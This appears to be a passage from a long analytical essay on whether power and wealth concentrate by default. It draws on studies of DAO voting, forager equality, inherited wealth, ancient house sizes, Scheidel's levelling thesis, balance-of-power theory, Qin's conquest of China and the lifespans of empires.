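*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), 52 of which had data on delegates. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42 percent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest about 98 percent. The researchers could check the minimum turnout for a valid vote in 38 organisations, and in about two-thirds of those the largest delegate could reach it alone. They stress that this doesn't prove that delegates use their power against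 other members. By Leach's definition, these figures are therefore a warning sign of oligarchy but don't establish it.

Power concentrates partly because of rules that organisations adopted for other reasons. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Of these, 36 require holders to register before voting, partly to keep tokens that belong to the organisation itself out of the count. In 32 of the 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

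Low registration can greatly increase a large holder's voting power. At Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, about 63 percent of all tokens were eligible to vote but only 19 percent were registered. Somebody who had registered a tenth of the eligible tokens would therefore control about a third of the votes that anyone could cast. Pahari and colleagues found that delegation and staking, which means locking tokens away for a time in return for a vote, also concentrated power.

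Two papers report similar concentration. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites Cong and colleagues' analysis of 342 DAOs, in which voters with more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 percent of voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds nearly everything. The coefficient for voting power exceeded 0.94 in every organisation studied.

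But this is poor evidence for Michels's mechanism, because people can buy votes. A DAO may be unequal from its first day, like a company with a few large shareholders. Most of these studies also describe a single moment, so they don't show whether power concentrates as an organisation grows.

Members of Germany's Pirate Party voted on proposals through a website called LiquidFeedback, where they could delegate their vote to another member. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) found that delegations became more unequally distributed over time and a few "super-voters" emerged. Power concentrated even though everyone started with one vote and nobody could buy more. But the super-voters often voted with the majority, so they used less power than they potentially had.

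### Why larger countries have less concentrated authority

Michels expected power to concentrate as an organisation grows, and Papazyan, whose model gives the iron law a mathematical form, expects the same of societies. Countries seem to follow the opposite pattern. In *A general theory of power concentration*, Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018) compared most sovereign states using data going back to the nineteenth century and found that more populous countries have less concentrated authority. They argue that this is because larger populations contain more groups with different interests, and those groups are less willing to trust a single authority.

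Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Concentration*, apply the same idea to how authority is divided horizontally, between institutions such as a president, a parliament and the courts, and vertically, between national, regional and local governments.

Both findings can be true because Michels described who controls a single organisation, whereas Gerring and colleagues measured how authority is divided among many. For example, a country of one million people might have a single government with ten leaders, while a country of 100 million has a national government and 20 regional ones, each with ten leaders. Authority is divided among more governments in the larger country, but ten people still lead each one.

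| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1 | 21 |
| Leaders | 10 | 210 |
| People per leader | 100,000 | About 476,000 |

No single group in the large country controls everything, so its authority is less concentrated by Gerring's measure. But the people who govern are a smaller share of the population, and each government may be as oligarchic as Michels expected. Michels similarly wrote that decentralising a party prevents one gigantic oligarchy but creates several smaller ones, each just as powerful in its own sphere.

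The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that even if every party is an oligarchy, a system of competing parties need not be one. Voters who can't control either of two parties can still replace one with the other. Michels had made a similar point in the 1915 English edition, where he named competition between parties as one of two remedies for oligarchy that democracy produces by itself. According to Drochon, Michels dropped this point from the 1925 edition, by which time he supported Mussolini.

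The figures for countries are averages, and China, with more than a billion people and one ruling party, is an exception. The figures also don't show that a large population causes authority to spread out. Regions may join a large country, or stay in one, only if they can keep their own governments, so divided authority could help countries become large.

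## How equal were societies that had no constitutions?

Parties, trade unions and countries have written rules, so it is hard to know how their members would share power without any. For most of human history nobody could write, and people lived without courts, elections or police. If power concentrates unless people build something to prevent it, these societies should have been very unequal. Many of them weren't, but whether that refutes the claim depends on what kept them equal.

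### Followers who ruled their leaders

Anthropologists used to explain equality among nomadic foragers mainly by their way of life. People who carry everything they own can't accumulate much, and nobody can build a lasting following in a group whose members come and go. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), Christopher Boehm objected that these undesigned limits explain too few cases, because equality also occurs among settled gardeners and among herders. He argued that egalitarian societies all have small local groups whose members dislike bossiness and act on that dislike.

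Boehm called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the followers dominate their leaders. He assumed that humans are as inclined to hierarchy as chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas, and that groups look equal only because the subordinates are firmly in control.

According to *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, the methods groups use to restrain such leaders escalate from criticism and ridicule through disobedience and desertion to removal and assassination. The anthropologist Richard Lee described the mildest kind among the !Kung of the Kalahari desert, who insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home so that the hunter won't become arrogant.

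Boehm collected examples of the harshest response, which was to kill the offender. A !Kung community might execute an extremely aggressive man. In parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, Aboriginal people killed men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made private deals with outsiders. A would-be ruler in such a group has no bodyguards or police, so killing him is fairly safe. It is more dangerous where clans avenge their dead, though a man's own clan can still kill him without starting a feud.

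A group that is equal in this way can still have a great deal of power over individuals. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* explains that, in Boehm's theory, an alliance that could kill the strongest man in the group could kill anybody else too, so cheats, troublemakers and people who supposedly brought bad luck were also at risk. By Weber's definition, the group as a whole has enormous power over each member, but no small part of it has much power over the rest.

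Ridicule and assassination are deliberate counterweights, even though nobody wrote them down, so forager equality doesn't show that power stays dispersed unaided. It also doesn't show that power concentrates without such customs, because that would take a comparison with similar groups that lacked them. Boehm's examples are all cases where the followers won, so they don't show how often a bully prevailed. Boehm did take some care not to find counterweights everywhere, leaving out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously singling out aggressive people.

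Critics doubt that foragers were generally equal. According to *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, the main evidence that they were comes from recent foragers, such as the !Kung and the Hadza of Tanzania. These groups are a biased sample because recent foragers mostly live on land that nobody else wanted. The peoples of the American Northwest Coast did not farm either, but they had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that many foragers of the last ice age may have lived more like them, on rich coasts and rivers that farmers and states later took over.

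The food supply probably explains much of the difference. When food is scattered and unpredictable, everyone benefits from sharing, because today's lucky hunter may need someone else's meat tomorrow. A salmon run returns to the same stretch of river every year, so a family can defend the spot and leave it to its children. If levelling customs alone had kept foragers equal, the kind of food they ate should have mattered much less.

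### What parents can pass on

*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues, 2009) compared the wealth of parents and their grown children in 21 populations, from the Ache foragers of Paraguay to farmers in early modern England. It defined wealth as anything that contributes to a household's well-being, and divided it into three kinds: strength and skill, social ties, and material goods such as land and livestock.

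For each kind of wealth, the researchers estimated a coefficient, β, that measures how much of their parents' advantage children keep. If β is 0.5, parents with 10 percent more wealth than average have children with about 5 percent more than average. The table also gives a Gini coefficient for each type of economy, which combines the three kinds of wealth, weighted by their importance. Horticulturalists grow crops without ploughs and have little or no market in land.

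| | β for strength and skill | β for social ties | β for material wealth | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.07 | no estimate | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Livestock had an average β of 0.66 and hunting success only 0.17. So if a herder owns twice the average number of animals, the children can expect about 58 percent more than average and the grandchildren 35 percent more. If a hunter brings home twice the average amount of meat, the figures are 12 and 2 percent.

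Herds and land pass down so reliably partly because parents can hand them over. Both are also visible, which makes it easier for rich families to marry one another. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* describes how animals multiply and how owners of large herds can build them up faster than owners of small ones. This is the case where p is above 1 and a lead grows by itself. Skill is harder to pass on, since a good hunter's child may have poor eyesight and neighbours can learn the same techniques. It is also easier for someone with few relatives to make friends than for a landless son in a farming village to acquire land.

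Being born rich still helped in the more equal societies. Among hunter-gatherers and horticulturalists, a child from the richest tenth was more than three times as likely to end up in that tenth as a child from the poorest tenth. Among farmers the richer child was about 11 times as likely, and among herders more than 20 times.

In the model that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues use, random shocks make households' wealth diverge in every generation, and inequality settles where the variance of log wealth equals the variance of those shocks divided by 1 − β². If β were 1, the effects of past shocks would never fade and inequality would grow without limit, as in Gibrat growth. But the average β for each kind of wealth is at most 0.67 in every type of economy, so inheritance typically raises inequality to a higher but stable level. The highest single estimate, 0.96 for cattle among the Sangu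 of Tanzania, is close to 1 but very imprecise.

Inheritance also explains less of the gap between the economies than the table suggests. If wealth follows a lognormal distribution, a Gini of 0.48 requires about four times the variance in log wealth that a Gini of 0.25 does. Raising the average β from the foragers' 0.19 to the farmers' 0.36 increases that variance by only about a tenth. The rest of the gap must come from much larger random shocks to farmers' wealth or from some other difference, and nobody has data on the size of the shocks.

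The estimates rest on uneven evidence. *The economics of early inequality* points out that the weights for each kind of wealth come from ethnographers' opinions, although Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues got similar results with weights they estimated from other data. Some samples are tiny, such as the 21 parent-child pairs for the camel herders of Chad. The farmers include English and German villagers who had courts and written wills, but land and livestock also passed down strongly among the Kipsigis of Kenya and the Yomut of Central Asia, with β between 0.36 and 0.64.

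Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the difference in how strongly wealth passes from parents to children to how people make a living, and 55 percent to customs and institutions. Among foragers, even material goods pass only weakly from parents to children, because such goods circulate among many people. Some herders in Madagascar spend much of a rich man's wealth on his funeral feast. Inheritance is a custom too, since a son gets his father's cattle only if the neighbours respect his claim. Concentration of wealth among herders therefore depends on social rules as much as equality among foragers does, and there is no obvious society without rules to treat as the default.

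### Reading inequality from the floors of houses

Archaeologists can't ask people in past societies how many cattle they owned, but they can measure their houses. The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average difference between two holdings, divided by twice the average holding. In a village with four houses of 40 square metres and one of 90, the average difference between two houses is 20 square metres and the average house is 50, so the Gini is 20/100, or 0.20. If the big house had 240 square metres, the Gini would be 0.50.

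A first large comparison, led in 2017 by the Washington State University archaeologist Timothy Kohler, found that wealth gaps generally grew with farming, and grew further in Eurasia than in the Americas. Eurasia had oxen and horses. Farmers with oxen could plough more land, which enriched some families and left others landless, and mounted warriors could conquer territory. Washington State University's *Charting wealth inequality across millennia* gives the highest Ginis in the ancient Old World as about 0.59, against 0.80 for the United States in 2000. That comparison exaggerates the modern increase, because the American figure measures net worth, which can vary far more between households than the floor space used for the ancient figures.

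Much more evidence became available in 2025, when PNAS published a collection of papers on housing inequality. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) studied about 47,000 houses from more than 1,100 sites and dated each site by how long farming had been common in its area.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini | Standard deviation |
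|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Farming alone did little to raise inequality at first. The large rise came more than a millennium later, along with a wider spread between equal and unequal places. Some foragers were already quite unequal, with Ginis reaching 0.38 among 16 fishing settlements on the Northwest Coast. The table doesn't trace the same societies through time, because its rows cover different parts of the world and 157 of the 241 sites in the fourth row are in Britain.

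A plausible explanation for the delay is that good land was plentiful at first. What a family could grow depended on how many people it had to work the land, and anyone who disliked a powerful neighbour could farm elsewhere. As population grew, land became scarcer than labour, and people without land depended on those who had it. Inequality also rose mainly in places that belonged to networks of larger and smaller settlements, and most of all in the towns at the top of those networks. Isolated villages kept a Gini of about 0.25 whether they farmed or not. Kohler and colleagues infer that moving to towns broke up the face-to-face groups in which levelling customs had worked. Evidence from houses can't confirm this, but the inference fits Boehm's point that egalitarian societies have small local groups.

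The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest provide a smaller test of the same idea. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, found larger wealth gaps when settlements lasted longer and when less unoccupied farmland was available. The freedom to leave seems to have limited inequality there without anybody planning it.

### Did size make inequality inevitable?

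In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) found only a weak link between a society's population and its housing inequality. The number of levels in the political hierarchy explained 16 percent of the variation in housing inequality among all sites and 27 percent among those with at least 50 measured houses. The most unequal places were generally in large, hierarchical societies, but other large societies stayed fairly equal. They conclude that growth made great inequality possible but did not cause it by itself.

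Economic growth predicts inequality no better. Ortman's *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* compares how fast average house size and housing inequality grew in different regions. *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman 2025) reports every combination of the two, including growth without more inequality. The best predictor was whether houses that were already large grew faster than small ones, which is premise 2 in terms of floor space. This happened in some periods but not in others.

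Feinman and colleagues think the form of government explains much of the difference in inequality. Regional experts scored each society on a scale from collective to autocratic rule, and the researchers added this score to the number of hierarchical levels. The combined measure explained 42 percent of the variation among sites with at least 50 measured houses. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were large, had collective rule by these scores, and had relatively low Ginis. All eight top-ranked centres with Ginis above 0.75, among them Babylon and Assur, were in south-west Asia, South America or Europe, where herd animals and metals gave rulers wealth that didn't depend much on other people's labour.

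This finding would support the view that institutions can restrain the powerful, but part of the link may come from counting the same evidence twice. One of the three things the experts scored was architecture, so an archaeologist who finds a palace may well score the society as autocratic, and the same palace raises the Gini. Kohler and colleagues also found that in the first 1,500 years of farming, more centralised government went with smaller housing gaps.

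### What a big house can't show

House sizes agree well with written records where both exist. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions give a wealth Gini of 0.51 and houses give 0.54. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents give an income Gini of 0.80 and houses give 0.75. But these are only a few well-documented places, and income and wealth are not the same as power. A large house may simply hold a large family, and a priest in a modest house may command obedience. The archaeologist Timothy Pauketat has argued that in parts of eastern North America power rested more on uniting people's beliefs than on possessions. Enslaved people's dwellings are also often hard to find, so house sizes can miss the most extreme power some people held over others.

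The numbers are also less certain than they look. *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence* (Fochesato and Bowles, 2026) corrects data from 431 sites and dates for problems such as small samples and the omission of households that owned nothing. Its best estimate for Mesopotamia under the Akkadian empire, around 2250 BC, is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.88. Excavators there have uncovered twice as many public buildings as homes, while satellite images of the same sites show the opposite. Averaging over hundreds of sites reduces random errors, but not a general tendency to miss the poor.

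Houses also can't show persistence, because floor plans don't reveal whether the same family stayed in the big house.

### War, farming and the rise of hierarchy

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), by Peter Turchin and colleagues, tested more directly what made societies hierarchical. It used Seshat, a historical database in which experts code features of past societies at regular intervals. Turchin and colleagues tested how well 17 possible causes, alone and in combination, predicted later changes in a society's size, its number of ranks and how specialised its government was. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. It did not include measures of the public goods that governments provided, which counts against the view that hierarchy grew because people needed someone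 to organise them.

This is better evidence than a comparison of societies at one moment, because the causes come before the effects. It still depends on experts' coding of patchy records, and the Seshat team had to retract an earlier paper, on moralising gods, after critics objected to how it handled missing data.

The evidence from houses only partly supports Turchin's result. Horse riding went with more housing inequality, as expected if cavalry strengthened rulers, but ironworking generally went with less. Iron was cheaper than bronze, so more people could own good tools, and rulers could arm much larger armies. Soldiers whom a ruler needs in large numbers can bargain for a share, as the barons did with a Norman king. Iron therefore seems to have produced bigger states with more ranks while narrowing the gap between ordinary houses and grand ones, which suggests that a taller hierarchy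 doesn't always give the top a larger share.

The link between war and inequality also varied. Before about 6,000 years ago, fortified settlements were no more unequal than unfortified ones, and sometimes slightly less so. Later, especially in western Asia, the fortified ones were more unequal. Kohler and colleagues report the explanation that early walls protected the whole community, while later ones mainly protected property.

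### Do only catastrophes make societies more equal?

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have almost always come from wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, or deadly plagues. He argued that inequality stays high or grows in peaceful and stable times. If he is right, peacetime rules have seldom reversed the concentration of wealth, which strongly supports the claim that wealth concentrates by default.

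In *The roots of inequality* (2017), Kohler describes four periods of growing inequality among the ancient Pueblo, each of which ended in violence and greater equality. The last ended as people abandoned the Mesa Verde area. In England, housing inequality fell after Roman rule ended around 410. But Feinman and colleagues found that housing inequality rose in central Mexico after the decline of Teotihuacan around 600. Teotihuacan had been a fairly equal city with collective government, so its fall may have removed restraints on the rich. The effect of a state's collapse on inequality seems to depend on whether the state had been enriching the few or restraining them.

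Plagues haven't had a uniform effect either, as the economic historian Guido Alfani has shown for Italy. After the Black Death of 1348, the richest tenth lost control of 15 to 20 percent of all wealth, and didn't recover its old share for about three centuries. Wages rose because workers were scarce, and the many deaths broke up large properties because estates were usually divided among heirs. The plague of 1630 killed about a third of the people in northern Italy but had no comparable effect. By then rich families had learned to use entails, legal arrangements that kept an estate whole however many relatives died.

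Alfani also found that inequality rose almost everywhere in Italy and the Low Countries between 1500 and 1800, even where the economy stagnated. He attributes the rise largely to taxes that states raised to pay for wars, which fell more heavily on the poor than on the rich. People who already had power designed those taxes, so the rise is not a clear case of concentration by default.

Most cases of inequality falling peacefully are modern. Income inequality fell in most of Latin America during the 2000s without war or revolution, though Scheidel doubted that this would last. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its richest families' share of wealth fell from the 1920s to the 1970s, much as it did in countries that fought. Scheidel replies that the threat of invasion made Sweden mobilise and raise taxes too. The economist Daniel Waldenström, in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), puts less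 weight on the wars and attributes most of the fall in Western countries to ordinary households acquiring homes and pensions.

The dispute is partly about how long after a war a fall in inequality still counts as its effect. The share of wealth held by the richest people in Britain was still falling in the 1970s, a generation after the last mass mobilisation. War may have made high inheritance taxes possible, but voters and parliaments then had to keep them in place through thirty years of peace.

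## Why has no state absorbed all the others?

Within a country, a parliament can tax the rich and a court can overrule a president, but no authority above the states can restrain a conqueror. Relations between states are therefore the nearest thing to a test of what happens without deliberate counterweights. Conquest and merger have greatly reduced the number of independent communities. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro guessed that there were about 600,000 in 1000 BC, most of them villages, while the United Nations now has 193 members. But no state has ever ruled everybody.

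### Balance-of-power theory

The best-known explanation is in the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Since nobody will reliably rescue a state from a conqueror, each state has to look after its own survival. Suppose four states have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of strength. If the strongest takes over the weakest, it will have 55, more than the other two together. Those two therefore have a reason to defend the weakest, even if they dislike it. They can form an alliance, which Waltz called external balancing. They can also arm, raise more revenue and copy the strongest state's methods, which he called internal balancing.

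The balance of power is a side effect of each of these governments trying to survive, and none of them has to want it. People form each alliance on purpose, but because nobody has to intend the overall balance, balancing is closer to an undesigned limit than to a constitution. Waltz expected balancing to work wherever independent states wished to survive.

States that could unite against a conqueror face the same free-rider problem that keeps subjects from rebelling. A distant state can leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours, and a neighbour can join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. Governments often can't tell which of several ambitious powers will become the most dangerous, so an alliance against one may help another to dominate.

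### Seven state systems outside modern Europe

Waltz drew his theory mostly from European history. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests it elsewhere with eight case studies of seven state systems. Two of the studies are about Rome.

| State system | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated until the Medes and Babylonians destroyed it |
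| Greece and Persia, 5th century BC | Persia ruled the Middle East but failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BC | Rome went on to dominate |
| India, about 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire came to rule most of the subcontinent |
| China, 656–221 BC | Qin conquered every rival |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain then conquered |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China was the senior power, and Korea and Vietnam paid it tribute |

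Kaufman and colleagues found that one power repeatedly came to dominate. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, an article on the same project, concludes that the cases contradict any theory that expects state systems to tend toward balance. Rome's rise shows how an alliance against one threat can help another. Around 200 BC, Rhodes, Pergamon and other smaller states asked Rome for help against the kings of Macedon and Syria. Rome defeated both kings, leaving nobody in the region strong enough to resist it.

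Kaufman and colleagues call a state a hegemon if it effectively controls another state's foreign policy, even without conquering it. Korea, for example, kept its own king and government while it paid tribute to China. The period each study covers also affects the result. The Chinese study stops in the year of Qin's victory, and the Indian one stops with the death of the emperor Ashoka, whose empire fell apart within about fifty years. Cases that end near an empire's peak are good evidence that balancing can fail, but not that dominance lasts.

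Defenders of the theory reply that it applies to some kinds of power and not to others. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over the last five centuries and found that European states often allied against a land power that threatened to dominate the continent. Alliances against the leading sea power, such as Britain in the nineteenth century, were rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Stephen Walt, who holds that states balance against threats rather than against strength itself, drew on the theory again in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) to explain how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

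These replies make the theory more accurate by making it narrower. They also don't account for Qin, a land power that threatened all its neighbours.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

For three centuries, the Chinese states of Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed, much as Waltz would expect. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui traces how Qin, a western state that had recently lost land to Wei, succeeded.

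Qin began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It removed nobles from the administration and appointed officials on merit, down to the village level. Every registered man received land, and in return owed taxes and military service. By one estimate, Qin took nearly two-thirds of what a household produced. Soldiers earned land and honours for victories, and risked torture or death if they deserted.

Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those. It took nearby territory first and used it as a base for the next attack, and it killed enemy soldiers in large numbers so that the losers could not rebuild.

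The other states seldom managed to form a *hezong*, an alliance against Qin. They responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. Qin's six rivals also used much of their strength fighting one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Until 284 BC, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin. That year an alliance crushed Qi, which removed one of the few states that could have stopped Qin.

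Qin worked to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a little under half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only 6. In 247 BC, allies under a single commander from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

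By 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that even all six rivals together could no longer match it. From then on, a state that joined an alliance against Qin risked destruction with little hope of winning. Qin conquered the last six states one by one between 230 and 221 BC.

The numbers of wars and alliances are better evidence than the stories of trickery, many of which come from texts that scholars compiled under the next dynasty, the Han, which had reasons to make Qin look bad. Hui doesn't think the outcome was inevitable, and thinks it may have stayed open until the alliance of 247 BC broke up. But the case is still a counterexample to Waltz's argument, because the six states wanted to survive, no authority stood above them, and Qin absorbed them all.

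Qin lasted only until 206 BC, when rebellions against its taxes and forced labour brought it down. The Han then rebuilt the empire using Qin's system of officials, so China soon had a single ruler again, though from a different family.

### Why nobody repeated Rome's success in Europe

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people. No later state has ruled more than about a fifth of Europe's people for long, although Justinian, Charlemagne, the Habsburg emperor Charles V and Napoleon built or tried to build large empires.

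Scheidel's explanation includes Europe's mountains, its broken coastline and its distance from the grasslands of Central Asia, from which mounted armies invaded China. He also stresses that after Rome fell, kings lost the ability to tax and had to share power with nobles, bishops and towns. Geography is probably the weaker part of the explanation, since Rome had overcome the same mountains and seas. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) adds that maps by the historian Philip Hoffman cast doubt on the idea that Europe's geography favoured competing states more than China's did.

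Hui also blames the weakness of European governments. When France and the Habsburgs fought over Italy from 1494, they hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices instead of building their own administrations. This raised soldiers and cash quickly but left less money for later wars, because lenders took over future taxes and officials who had bought their posts kept part of the revenue. In 1575 the Spanish crown stopped paying its creditors, and the next year its unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, a city they were supposed to hold for Spain.

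Revolutionary France abolished many of these arrangements. It introduced mass conscription, a national tax system and promotion on merit, much as Qin had done, and by 1810 Napoleon dominated most of the continent. Hui gives several reasons why he went no further. The French Revolution alarmed every monarch in Europe at once, whereas for decades Qin didn't look unusually dangerous, because it had copied and improved reforms its rivals already knew. Many of the states Napoleon conquered also had too few competent officials to be turned quickly into French provinces, while Qin could take over the officials and tax registers of the states it conquered.

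Britain, safe behind the Channel, also paid for alliances against France and sent troops of its own. Levine and Modica point out that as soon as Napoleon's army marched on Moscow in 1812, Wellington advanced in French-held Spain. By then, keeping the continent divided had been an explicit British aim for about a century, and the balance of power had been a stated goal of the 1713 treaties of Utrecht. Europe inspired Waltz's theory but is a poor test of it, because Europeans partly kept the balance on purpose.

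### Distance, garrisons and copied weapons

Distance also limits conquest, even when no one forms an alliance against the conqueror. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), described how an army weakens as it moves away from home, and called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose one state has a strength of 100 at home, another has 80, and each loses 1 unit for every 100 kilometres it travels. If their capitals are 3,000 kilometres apart, the stronger state arrives at the other's capital with 70 and loses. If railways halve the loss, it arrives with 85 and wins. An army can also start from somewhere closer, which is why the cities Qin captured were so useful to it.

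A conqueror also needs enough tax from new land to cover the cost of occupying it. An empire twice as wide as its neighbour has about four times as much land to tax and only twice as much frontier to guard, so up to a point defence gets cheaper relative to the land taxed. But distant provinces need more soldiers, and their taxes take longer to arrive. If a province yields 10 units of tax a year, and a garrison costs 4 units plus 1 for every 100 kilometres from the capital, conquest stops being profitable at 600 kilometres. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that every expanding state eventually reaches such a point. Napoleon went beyond it when he took more than 400,000 soldiers into Russia and lost most of them.

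A leading state can also lose its advantage when others adopt its weapons and methods. Gunpowder weapons spread from China to Europe, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. But copying can help a new conqueror too. Qin learned its reforms largely from Wei and then used them to conquer Wei. Copying makes it harder for a state to stay ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that strength will be spread more evenly.

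### The size and lifespan of empires

The political scientist Rein Taagepera spent decades measuring the territory of empires from historical atlases. These are some of the peaks in his data, with their share of the world's land, including Antarctica.

| Empire | Peak | Million km² | Share of world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 220 BC | 2.3 | 1.5% |
| Rome | AD 117 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Mongol | About 1300 | 24.0 | 16% |
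| Qing China | 1790 | 14.7 | 10% |
| Russian | 1895 | 22.8 | 15% |
| British | 1920 | 35.5 | 24% |

Area is a rough measure of power, because much of the land in the Mongol and Russian empires was nearly empty and the British let local rulers govern many of their colonies. Still, the largest empires of the last thousand years were far bigger than Rome. The largest of all, the British Empire, ruled less than a quarter of the world's land and lost almost all of it within fifty years.

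Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used Taagepera's data to study how long 41 ancient empires lasted. The average was about 220 years, and an empire's risk of collapse in any given year didn't depend on its age. An empire had about a 37 percent chance of falling within the next century, whether it was 50 years old or 300. If ruling for a long time had entrenched empires, the older ones should have been safer. A moderate effect could have gone undetected with only 41 cases, but there is no sign here of the lock-in that premise 3 requires.

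### When to expect a single hegemon

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, try to explain why some regions had one ruler for most of their history and others didn't. In their model, societies gain and lose land one unit at a time, and a state much stronger than its opponents rarely loses any. The outcome depends most on the strength of outsiders who can interfere in the region but whom geography protects from it. The formula adds their strength to both sides. A hegemon with 100 units that faces outsiders with 10 is 11 times as strong as rebels who have nothing of their own (110 against 10). If the outsiders have 50, the ratio drops to 3 (150 against 50).

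Suppose two equally strong states contest ten provinces. While both hold land, each is equally likely to win or lose the next province. Once one state holds all ten, the other can return only through a rebellion. If a rebellion is a hundred times less likely to win a province than a state at war, one state or the other will hold all ten 96 percent of the time. If it is ten times less likely, that share is 69 percent. If outsiders make a rebellion as likely to succeed as a state at war, the share is 18 percent.

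Levine and Modica calculate that a single power ruled China for 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87 percent of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84 percent of 1,201 years. The main exceptions were India and Europe after Rome. Scandinavia had about 5 percent as many people as continental Europe, and England about 8 percent. Central Asia had about 5 percent as many people as India, whereas Mongolia had less than half a percent as many as China.

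The percentages depend on where one draws a region's borders and on what counts as ruling it. Levine and Modica count the Song dynasty as China's hegemon from 960 to 1127, although the rival Liao dynasty held part of the north. They also count England as Britain's hegemon since 1066, although Scotland was independent for most of the period until 1707. Even in China, the same people didn't stay in power, since the 72 percent is divided among ten regimes.

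Population is also a poor measure of how dangerous outsiders are. The Mongols were few, but they had conquered all of China by 1279. Outsiders may also help to create empires. Peter Turchin found in 2009 that over 90 percent of the largest empires before 1800 arose in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. He argues that farmers united to resist mounted raiders, while the raiders united to rob or tax larger states. Levine and Modica object that India also faced raiders from one direction but seldom had a single ruler. Both sides could be right about different outsiders. England gained from keeping France and Austria apart, whereas raiders who threaten every village on a frontier give those villages a reason to accept one king.

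Levine and Modica (2022) added military technology to their theory. They argue that cannons made city walls less useful, so states needed large defensive forces, which helped less extractive governments survive in Europe. In China, Genghis Khan's conquests weakened the outsiders who might have broken up an empire. This version fits the three regions better than the first, but it uses two main causes to explain only three main cases. Another of their models (Levine and Modica, 2016) implies that strong outside intervention can keep the weak independent, but that the result is a lasting cold peace.

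### Nuclear weapons and the present distribution of power

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between strength and conquest. Suppose a much stronger attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a state's 300 warheads before launch. If the chances are independent, there is still a 95 percent chance that at least one survives. Few conquests would be worth losing a city, so a small arsenal can protect its owner against a far richer enemy, but it doesn't protect anyone else. In 2022 Russia, one of nine states with nuclear weapons, invaded Ukraine, which had none.

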